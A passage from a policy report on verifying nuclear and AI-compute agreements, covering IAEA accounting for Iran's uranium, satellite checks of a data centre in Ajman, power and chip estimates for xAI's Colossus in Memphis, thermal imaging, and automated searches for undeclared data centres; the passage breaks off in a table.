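where PB is the stock they measured at the start of the period, X is what has arrived since, Y is what has left, and PE is the stock they measure at the end. If MUF is larger than measurement errors can explain, somebody may have taken material. For the 60 per cent uranium at Isfahan, the IAEA has only the first figure, a little over 200 kilograms. A lorry at the entrance suggests that X or Y may be more than zero, but the lorry could be carrying rubble, ventilation equipment or 42 kilograms of uranium.

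The IAEA most needs to know how much enriched uranium Iran has, and it can find out only from inside the sites. Inspectors count and weigh the cylinders, and measure the radiation from the uranium to determine how far it has been enriched. If they then seal a cylinder and later find the seal intact, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. It has lost that continuity at the damaged sites, and satellite images cannot restore it, because they do not measure the material and there are gaps between them.

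The uncertainty grows with time. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by 13 November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. The Business Times reports that the agency also does not know where 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium is.

In February 2026 the IAEA said it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stock "at the affected facilities". In June it said this of the whole stock, because it had lost access everywhere except Bushehr. In both reports it also said it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water work, or how many centrifuges Iran had. The number of centrifuges was already uncertain before the bombing, because inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and test them in February 2021 and have not regained it. This uncertainty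 makes the missing uranium more worrying, because Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it further.

In November Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. His statement reflects the limits of what his inspectors can check and is not a finding that Iran has taken uranium for weapons.

### Iran's objections to outside information

Much of the earlier investigation relied on documents and intelligence from other governments. Iran called many of the documents forgeries and complained that the IAEA would not always give it copies. North Korea had made a similar objection to American images in 1993. The IAEA responded to Iran's objections in November 2011, saying that its information came from more than ten member states, its own work and Iran itself, and was consistent enough to be credible overall.

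This was a reasonable answer, but the number of states is weak evidence by itself, because ten governments may be repeating one source and the IAEA cannot always tell. Its own findings and Iran's statements were therefore more valuable than another intelligence report that agreed with the first. At Parchin, for example, the IAEA could check the governments' claim about a chamber by comparing it with commercial satellite images and, belatedly, by visiting the site.

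In September 2026, Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi objected more broadly that the claims against Iran did not rest on "objective evidence" (Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He also told the Board that they ignored the assessment of 2015, after which it had closed the file. Grossi wrote to Iran in October that the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 concerned possible undeclared material that the IAEA had identified since 2020, not the questions closed in 2015.

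Najafi also argued that the Board could not find Iran in non-compliance when the IAEA had never shown that Iran diverted nuclear material. However, the Board based its June 2025 finding on Iran's failure to cooperate. Iran's safeguards agreement also covers cases in which the IAEA cannot verify that no material was diverted, as the Board found for North Korea in 1993. Otherwise, a state could avoid any finding against it by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

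Iran also worries about who might get information from inspections. In November 2026 the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this could lead IAEA inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi replied in a letter that his inspectors would make efforts to protect confidential information. He can set rules for his staff, but he cannot control what the United States does with its own intelligence. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and military action did follow IAEA findings twice in 18 months.

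The most serious objection is that inspections are impossible under the threat of bombing. Najafi pointed out that the IAEA itself had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons. The agency replies that Iran cannot suspend the agreement or make its cooperation conditional on an end to the threats, and says it is ready to discuss how to visit the damaged sites safely. It has also asked for a written report on the uranium, which Iran could send without letting inspectors in.

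Such a report would show the IAEA where to start checking, but it could also help an attacker choose what to bomb, which may be one reason Iran has not sent it. In mid-November 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not return to the damaged facilities until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

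## The Ajman data centre, compared with its builder's announcements

Khazna Data Centers, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a large data centre in Ajman, another of the United Arab Emirates. It has said publicly when work began, how far it had got and when the site would open. In a study published by the Federation of American Scientists in spring 2026, Christina Krawec compared these announcements with satellite images of the site from the same period.

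Krawec used to work at the IAEA, according to her Federation of American Scientists biography, *Christina Krawec*. Her method also comes from nuclear work. The federation's *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* uses the example of a Chinese reactor to set out four steps: establish the context, collect images, analyse them and draw conclusions.

### What Khazna announced and what the images showed

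In mid-October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre covering 100,000 square metres, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The company said builders had already broken ground and would finish in 15 months (Zawya, *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, 2024). In an interview reported in Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024), Khazna's chief executive said he expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025.

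These two dates seem inconsistent, because 15 months from mid-October 2024 is January 2026. They would agree if Khazna counted the 15 months from between April and June 2024, or planned to open part of the site before finishing the rest.

In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete and that it would finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026, according to a press release on Mid-East.Info. The table lists both announcements and the eight free images Krawec used, in date order.

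| Date | Source | What it showed or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | Google Earth image | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | Sentinel-2 image (10 m) | The outline of the site and a dark line across disturbed ground |
| Mid-October 2024 | Khazna | Work has begun and will take 15 months; operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| 16 November 2024 | Google Earth image | The dark line is an unfinished road |
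| 3 April 2025 | Google Earth image | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | Khazna | Steel structures complete; initial phase to finish in December 2026 |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Google Earth images | Pale slabs, probably concrete, going down over a dark base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | Google Earth image | Metal framing nearly complete, but bare foundation at the eastern end |
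| 13 November 2025 | Sentinel-2 image (10 m) | Much of the roof in place |

The claim that work had begun was accurate. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* also reported the start that week and put the cost at about $272 million.

Khazna's claim about the steel was probably wrong. Krawec relies mainly on the image of 3 April, but the company made the claim 18 days later, and builders can put up a lot of steel in that time. The later images are stronger evidence, because on 22 August, four months after the announcement, there was still bare foundation at the eastern end of the building. If the frame was incomplete then, it cannot have been complete in April, unless somebody had taken part of it down.

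An opening in the third quarter of 2025 was also implausible. On 22 August, Khazna had 39 days left to finish the frame, add the roof and walls, install the cooling equipment and test everything.

This delay was clear without satellite images, because Khazna's own April announcement gave a date 15 months later than the original one. The original schedule was also doubtful from the start, since it allowed less than a year from the announcement, well short of the usual 18 to 30 months. The images were more useful for the steel claim, which no other public source contradicted at the time.

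The press offered little independent evidence. The website of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that backs Khazna, carried the October announcement in almost the same words as Zawya (G42, 2024). So did the local power utility, EtihadWE, in *Khazna announces the UAE's first AI-optimised data center* (2024). In April, MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* and Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* both attributed the steel claim to the company, so they don't independently confirm it.

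### What free images could and could not settle

A site of 100,000 square metres fills about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. That is enough to show that someone has marked out a large plot and disturbed the ground, which was all Khazna had claimed in October 2024. But Krawec needed the sharper image from November to identify the dark line as a road.

A 10-metre image would have been too coarse to check the steel claim, because a beam half a metre wide that crosses a whole pixel covers only 5 per cent of it. In a 50-centimetre image, the same beam is a line one pixel wide. The roof was easier to see in the Sentinel-2 image of November 2025, because a roof over a hall this size covers hundreds of pixels.

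Coarse images also work well for measuring a site's area. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, used free Sentinel-2 images to measure the land area of three American data centres whose locations it already knew.

Google Earth's images are sharper, but its users cannot choose when the satellite takes them. Krawec had no image from the 138 days between 16 November 2024 and 3 April 2025, and the builders began the foundations during that gap. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over about every five days, so more of their free images could have narrowed down the start date. A verifier with a budget could instead order a sharp image taken in the week of an announcement. Krawec puts the price of a recent image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

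### Eight stages of construction

Krawec used the Ajman images to derive a sequence of eight stages by which analysts could judge how far along other data centres are. She names the stages without listing signs for each, but her images of Ajman and of finished data centres suggest what to look for.

| Stage | What is visible from above | What an observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Site clearing | Levelled ground, fences, storage units | Somebody is preparing to build, but the purpose is unclear |
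| 2. Data hall planning | The outline of the site and its first roads | How large the site will be |
| 3. Foundation work | Base layers and slabs in the shape of the hall | The hall's length and width, and possibly the layout of its racks |
| 4. Steel framing | Thin metal lines on top of the foundation | How much of the hall is standing |
| 5. Roofing | A solid surface spreading over the frame | The shell is nearly closed, and the inside will soon be hidden |
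| 6. Cladding | Walls, mostly in images taken at an angle | The building is nearly weatherproof |
| 7. Ventilation, substations and cooling | Transformers, fans and rows of equipment | The building is probably a data centre, and roughly how much power it could use |
| 8. Commissioning | Little change, apart from vehicles and perhaps heat | The equipment may be starting up |

The foundation stage may be the most valuable to a verifier, because the interior is visible until the roof covers it. Krawec thinks analysts could sometimes estimate the number of rows of racks from the foundations, and from this the data centre's capacity. She does not make such an estimate for Ajman.

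The stages can overlap. In August 2025 most of the Ajman building had a steel frame while its eastern end was still bare foundation. An analyst who had to assign the whole building to one stage would lose this information, which matters because the eastern end contradicted Khazna's claim.

The images of Ajman end at the fifth stage, so the case provides no evidence about the last three. Commissioning is likely to be the hardest to recognise, because most of the remaining work is indoors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using thermal images to detect it, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

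SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, reports in its *Vulcan Holiday Update* that it flew thermal drones over two data centre campuses in Virginia in December 2025. The company changed its record of a project's status where the heat readings contradicted that record. This suggests that heat can reveal things other sources miss. But SynMax was describing its own product, and a drone can fly much closer than a satellite, though it may need permission.

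### How much the case can prove

Krawec concedes that Khazna may have used "steel structures" to mean steel that a factory had finished but builders had not yet put up, or the frame for the first phase only. The second reading has some support in the press release, which mentions the steel and the initial phase in the same sentence. If the first phase was the western part of the building, bare ground to the east would not contradict the claim. An analyst would need to know where the first phase ended to test this, but Khazna's announcements do not specify it.

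Krawec describes the April press release as either optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead than it was. The images cannot show whether it was either of these or just carelessly worded. The press release also gave the much later completion date, which someone trying to hide a delay is unlikely to have included. Data centres in the region are also often late. DLA Piper's *Data Centres* (2025), a law firm's note that mentions the Ajman project, lists delays, budget overruns, design changes and staff shortages among the usual problems.

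Krawec also knew the site's location and what Khazna had said about it before she read the images. In May 2024, before the announcement, an analyst would have seen two construction yards near a power station and a housing development, with nothing to suggest a data centre. Knowing the claims in advance can influence how an analyst interprets ambiguous features in an image.

The study shows that comparing satellite images with a builder's announcements is feasible, but one site is not enough to tell how often the comparison gives the right answer. Sources other than the images support two of Krawec's findings, that work had begun by October 2024 and that the site would not open on time. But a method that was wrong one time in five would still get both right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), if the findings were independent. Nobody has published site records that could confirm her conclusions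 about the steel.

A better test would be to give analysts undated images of many data centres, ask them to name the stage of each, and compare their answers with the builders' records. Enough sites are now known to try this. Epoch AI was tracking 86 data centres, according to a September 2026 update listed in its *AI data centers*.

The images also tested only some of Khazna's claims. None of the eight shows whether the building will have 20 halls or 100 megawatts of capacity. They could not confirm that the site is "AI-optimised" either, because satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

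### Since November 2025

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, approved the design documents for Ajman on 24 February 2026, according to ITWeb's *Khazna Awarded Uptime Tier III Certification of Design Documents* (2026). The documents describe 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The approval gives some support to Khazna's figures, but it covers only the plans. The institute certifies finished data centres separately, and had done so for 22 of Khazna's 30 sites in the UAE.

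Khazna does not appear to have announced an opening since then. BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026) still gave December 2026 for the initial phase. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a commercial profile, gives the same month but dates the completion of the steel to early or mid-2026, a year later than Khazna claimed. The profile's date for the steel may be a mistake, because the roof was already visible in November 2025.

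New images could help test the December date, but war in the region may have made recent images harder to get. In April 2026, Particle News' *DIA Flags Chinese AI Firms Tracking U.S. Forces* reported that the American government had asked satellite companies to withhold recent images of Iran and nearby conflict areas. It is unclear whether the request covered Ajman, which lies across the Gulf from Iran. European Sentinel-2 images could show whether the roof was finished, but not whether the cooling fans were in place.

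### Compared with a state's declaration

Krawec's procedure is similar to the IAEA's check of a nuclear site declaration, because in both an analyst looks for a mismatch between a written claim and dated images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using satellite images to check declarations about data centres in the same way. According to the paper, the images would probably reveal major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure, though less precisely than inspectors could.

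However, a press release is a poor substitute for a declaration, because Khazna had no duty to announce anything, define its terms or explain the mismatch. The IAEA could have asked a state what it meant by "steel structures" and, under an Additional Protocol, perhaps sent inspectors to look. An agreement on data centres could avoid much of the ambiguity by defining each stage in advance, for example by requiring the builder to report the date the last roof beam was in place.

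Khazna also had a reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas somebody evading an AI agreement would be more likely to understate theirs. An operator might claim that a data centre was still under construction when its chips were already running. Images of the frame and roof would not expose this, so the verifier would have to recognise the last two stages, which the Ajman images do not cover.

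## xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and estimating power and chips from images

The images of Ajman stop before cooling equipment was visible at the building. Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has been running since 2024, so analysts can look for everything a finished site should have. It belongs to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Outsiders can compare estimates from images with figures the company and the local utility have given for the site.

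### Reading the site from above

Krawec's study for the Federation of American Scientists also covers Colossus, using an image taken on 19 October 2025. The table lists what she identified.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What an analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | The largest building, in the middle of the site | Little without the equipment around it |
| Three substations | Thin steel frames that cast sharp shadows | Roughly how much power the grid could supply |
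| Gas turbines | Neat rows facing the same way, with square air filters | The site can generate some of its own power |
| Backup generators | Rows of pale, container-like boxes without fans | The site is meant to keep running in a power cut |
| Cooling towers | Large blocks, each with a row of big fans | Roughly how much heat the site can remove |
| Air-cooled chillers | Smaller units in rows, with many small fans | The same |

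xAI did not build the hall. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes it as a former Electrolux building and dates the first construction work, a new road, to 24 April 2024. By 11 August, less than four months later, Epoch AI estimates that the site had computing capacity equal to 25,000 H100s. The stages seen at Ajman would have been of little use here, because the foundations, frame and roof already existed. An analyst would have had to notice new equipment around an old building.

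Krawec estimated the power supply from the substations. In July 2024 Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, marked two of them on a Google Earth image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. The third covers about as much ground as the 150-megawatt one, so she inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This matches the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, had requested another 150, and would get them through a new substation.

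The utility's announcement came months before the image, so this was not a blind prediction. The inference also needed the published capacity of a similar substation at the same site, because without it an analyst would have had only the area of a concrete lot.

A finished substation may not be supplying power. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the third substation looked complete but not connected to the building. An image from February 2026 showed red cables linking the two.

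### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power mainly from its cooling equipment, using the procedure described in its *Methodology*. Jean-Stanislas Denain, an Epoch AI researcher, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little other information about power.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, preferably in an image with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, then counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans and each unit's floor space. Epoch AI uses these features to estimate how much heat one unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It has separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers.

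The total then gives the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers and their network:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a correction for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. A second formula adds the electricity used for cooling and everything else on the site:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

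Epoch AI normally sets peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for others.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows how well the first step can work. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

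144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 megawatts.

The estimate is within 1 per cent of this. Omaha is one of only two sites where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and it calls both results near-perfect. At other sites, Epoch AI found that the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of other reference values, such as estimates from the number of chips.

The errors at a new site are probably larger. Epoch AI says its maximum error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, including the fan speed, which a still image does not show. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that would leave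 a one in five chance that the true value is outside the range of 214 to 420 megawatts.

The analyst also has to identify the cooling type correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no visible cooling equipment, though one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

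For these reasons, Epoch AI looks for other evidence wherever it can. For the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it has six sources, including substations, gas turbines, cooling equipment and direct reports. These give estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. The best evidence is usually the number and type of chips, which allow an estimate of IT power that doesn't rely on cooling fans, but analysts normally have to get this information from the company.

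### What 300 megawatts means at Colossus

According to Krawec, Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus gave roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, which is consistent with the published figure of 300. She helped annotate the images in Epoch AI's database, so this isn't an independent test of its method. The range is also so wide that a true value of 220 or 450 would have fit equally well.

The 300 megawatts are also a poor check on the estimate, because they are what xAI requested from the utility and exclude the gas turbines on the site. In June 2026 Epoch AI put the IT power at 340 megawatts. With its usual values for peak PUE, the whole facility would need between 408 and 476 megawatts at full load, well above the utility's supply. The turbines could make up the difference, or Epoch AI's PUE values may be too high for this site.

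In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus's computing capacity, which it said was more than 300 megawatts. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic meant IT power. If so, the utility and Anthropic gave nearly the same number for different quantities.

Epoch AI probably made little use of the images for most of its dated figures for Colossus. It lists 35 megawatts for 25,000 H100-equivalents, 139 for 100,000 and 278 for 200,000. The power is almost exactly proportional to the number of chips, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated it from reported chip numbers. Musk had published a breakdown of the chips. The figures may well be accurate, but they are not evidence that somebody could have reached them by counting fans in the images.

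In September 2025 Epoch AI saw in images that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers, so it lowered its estimate of the IT power from 340 to 268 megawatts. It restored the higher figure in November, when the third substation was due to be supplying the building. By February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers.

Krawec's image was taken midway through this work. She describes Colossus as unique in using both chillers and cooling towers, but xAI was replacing one with the other. An analyst who counted every visible unit as working would probably have overestimated the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's lower figure is also uncertain, because no published record shows that xAI switched off any chips during those weeks.

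Even a correct estimate of capacity does not show how much electricity a site uses. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, used 48 to 70 per cent for 403 American sites, with 58 per cent as their central case. At 58 per cent, a 300-megawatt site would draw 174 megawatts on average. Many of those sites do ordinary cloud computing, so a data centre that trains AI models day and night could run closer to capacity.

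### From megawatts to chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a quick conversion of 10 megawatts to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 300 megawatts could support about 300,000.

The conversion leaves 300 watts per H100 for everything besides the chip, which is probably too little. In separate work, Epoch AI multiplied the chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, which already brings an H100 to about 1,270 watts. Its figures for Colossus imply about 1,390 watts of IT power per H100, excluding cooling.

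Epoch AI's own formula for the number of chips takes these overheads into account:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the parts of the server other than the chips, and the IT overhead, set at 1.14, covers other computing equipment. To express the result in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second and divides by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. It counts 8-bit operations because it believes that most of the largest training runs use them.

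The computing capacity a site gets from each megawatt depends heavily on the type of chip. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips to Colossus. Epoch AI estimates that they raised the site's IT power by 62 megawatts, or 22 per cent, and its computing capacity by 76,000 H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent. Each B200 counts as about two and a half H100s but needs only about one and a half times the power of one. The nearby Colossus 2, which uses only B200s and the still newer B300s, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents at 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, or about 1,180 per megawatt, compared with about 720 for a site full of H100s.

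The table applies Epoch AI's ratios to 300 megawatts. The last column treats this as the power of the whole facility, so it first divides by a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Chips in the building | H100-equivalents if 300 MW is IT power | H100-equivalents if 300 MW is facility power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s only | 216,000 | 154,000 |
| The mix at Colossus in 2026 | 244,000 | 174,000 |
| B200s only | 368,000 | 263,000 |

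The same 300 megawatts could thus power anything from 154,000 to 368,000 H100-equivalents, even if the power figure were exactly right. Colossus has about 230,000 chips, according to reports that Epoch AI used, but they amount to 276,000 H100-equivalents because each B200 counts as more than one H100.

An analyst cannot tell chip types apart from outside a data centre. When a company has not disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner is thought to have bought, assuming that chips go into use about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes B200s for a Microsoft data centre that opened by the second quarter of 2025. This method is reasonable for companies whose purchases are fairly well known, but less so for an operator who bought chips secretly or moved them from another site. An operator could also replace old chips with new ones. Changing from H100s to B200s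 at the same IT power would raise a site's computing capacity by about 70 per cent, possibly with little change outside.

### The turbine dispute

Colossus needed more electricity than the grid could initially supply, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Aerial photographs played a large part in the dispute over them. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives an account of the dispute with dates. The Center was a party to the dispute, as it represented local groups that opposed the turbines.

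Residents reported turbines at the site in summer 2024. That August the Shelby County Health Department, which issues local air permits, told the Center that it had no permits on record for them. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. In April the Center published aircraft photographs showing 35 turbines.

Krawec calls this a clear violation, writing that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The Center's dates contradict her. If those dates are right, xAI had applied for 15 turbines but had no permit for any of them when the aircraft flew over. No 15-turbine limit was yet in force, and the legal question was whether xAI needed a permit.

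According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, the health department answered that a company could run turbines without a permit as long as they were temporary. The Center argued in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* that 35 turbines would emit enough pollution to require a "major source permit", whatever xAI called them.

In June 2025 the Center gave notice that it intended to sue, and xAI removed the extra turbines. The department approved 15 turbines on 2 July. The Center appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, without deciding whether the earlier turbines had been illegal. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated in a revised rule that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. This supports the Center's reading of the law, though it came months after the extra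 turbines had gone.

The satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, three fewer than the permit allows. The turbines are easy to count, and Krawec points out that satellite images could have replaced the flight in April. But the count is useful only to someone who knows what the permit says, and it does not show whether xAI was meeting any limits the permit set on emissions or running hours.

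### Installed or running

After the photographs appeared, the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, so the Southern Environmental Law Center arranged a second flight with a thermal camera. Running turbines give off very hot exhaust, and the thermal images showed more than 30 in use. The Center said in a press release that May that this was nearly all of them (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025).

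This is strong evidence against the mayor's claim, at least for the time of the flight. One set of images cannot show how long the turbines had been on or how much electricity they were producing. xAI could have run 15 on most days and twice as many on that one, though nobody seems to have offered this explanation.

A similar dispute followed over the gas power plant that serves Colossus 2, across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports on thermal drone footage of turbines operating there. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, is helping to sue xAI over 27 turbines that it says had no permits. Mississippi's regulator approved 41 turbines in March 2026, and the Center has appealed.

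Exhaust gases are another sign that turbines are running. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured this pollution from the Southaven plant using TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that observes the United States every hour. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so TEMPO cannot pick out single turbines, and nearby traffic or industry could complicate the measurement. A data centre that took all its power from the grid would produce no such plume nearby.

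### Thermal images from satellites

A foreign government is unlikely to let aircraft or drones get close to a site, but a thermal satellite can image it from orbit. The British company SatVu has published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Bitcoin miners use specialised computers that also run hot, so the site needs cooling and electrical equipment similar to an AI data centre's.

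SatVu says the heat of rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards in the image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. The claim is plausible, but in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, Lagonsin (2026) attributes it to the company throughout and mentions no comparison with the operator's records. That comparison would be the obvious test, because the afternoon sun could also have warmed a roof.

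The image was public by January 2026, so it can't have come from HotSat-2, which SatVu did not launch until the end of March. It does show what a sensor with HotSat-2's resolution can do.

SatVu makes broader claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a page aimed at investors. It says its satellites can detect when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it, and can monitor sites in any weather. Detecting the start of operations would be valuable to a verifier, since ordinary images show that stage least well, but the page gives no example of a start date that SatVu identified before the owner announced it. The weather claim is hard to accept because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared light as well as visible light.

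A SatVu manager, Thomas Cobti, told the space-industry publication Payload that thermal images let people see "sort of what is happening underneath the structure". Analysts have to infer this from the heat of the outer surfaces. A warm transformer suggests that electricity is flowing through it, but the image does not show whether that electricity powers AI chips, bitcoin miners or a pump.

HotSat-2's sensor also limits its temperature measurements. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it works in the mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. Satellites that measure the exact temperature of the sea compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air, which HotSat-2 cannot do. This should matter little when an analyst compares two cooling units in the same image, because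 the air above them is nearly the same. It could matter more when the analyst compares a dry day in January with a humid one in July.

For similar reasons, a thermal image is a doubtful way to measure a site's power. Cooling towers shed much of their heat by evaporating water, and chillers by blowing air, so their surface temperature is only loosely related to how much heat they remove. Analysts would do better to estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, and use the thermal image to judge which units are switched on.

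### Heim and Pilz's objection

Krawec reports that Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of AI computing, doubted in 2024 that images could reveal much about power use, chip type or the number of chips. Epoch AI published its database a year later.

The objection is now too strong if it refers to power capacity, which Epoch AI can usually estimate within a factor of 1.4 if the cooling equipment is visible and the analyst identifies it correctly. The objection still holds for power consumption, which depends on how heavily the operator uses the chips. Thermal images may eventually help estimate consumption, but the published examples only distinguish active equipment from idle equipment.

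Heim and Pilz are right about the type of chip. Every estimate for Colossus that distinguishes H100s from B200s relies on what somebody said or on sales information. Since the number of chips depends on both power and chip type, errors in the two multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates the IT power of an unfamiliar site at 300 megawatts and doesn't know whether it uses H100s or B200s. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have from 154,000 to 515,000 H100-equivalents.

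Images show even less about who is using the chips. Anthropic took over the computing capacity of Colossus around June 2026. Epoch AI examined an image from mid-June and found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building.

Krawec replies that images still show construction and outdoor equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that a site with many chips needs transmission lines and other electrical infrastructure that even free satellite images can show. The paper notes that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar infrastructure, so power lines alone do not show which kind of facility they supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite and infrared images as most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

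How much the disagreement matters depends on the rule a verifier has to check. If an agreement required operators to declare every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, the unfamiliar site would exceed the limit even at the bottom of its estimated range, and the verifier would have good reason to ask about it. If the limit were 300,000, the verifier could not tell from the images whether the site exceeded it, and someone would have to go inside and count the chips.

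## Searching for data centres nobody has declared

Every estimate for Colossus started from a known address. Under an AI agreement, someone would also have to find data centres that operators had not declared, possibly without a press release or newspaper report giving their location. Software could search satellite images of a whole country for buildings that look like data centres. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published the Data Center Classifier, a program that tries to recognise them.

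### How Clymer's program performed

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program recognised every data centre in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own estimate of what satellites can find on Clymer's results.

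Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained, the false positive rate (the share of other buildings that the program wrongly labelled as data centres), or whether Clymer tested the program on images he had not used to develop it. Without these details, 100 per cent could be an impressive result or a fairly weak one.

The size limit is uncertain too. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. The limit is also based on only four misses, and a program that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single analysis, that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in published research.

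Before Clymer, Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers to find data centres in satellite images, and chose their settings by how accurately they sorted a set of examples. This work was a thesis at South Dakota State University, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, which is catalogued under Landsat. Landsat images had a resolution of 30 metres in the 1990s feasibility studies for the IAEA. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about two pixels.

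### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose that the program's true miss rate for large data centres is m. If the test sites are a random sample, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table shows what the rule implies for samples of different sizes.

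| Large sites tested, all found | Highest plausible miss rate (exact) | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
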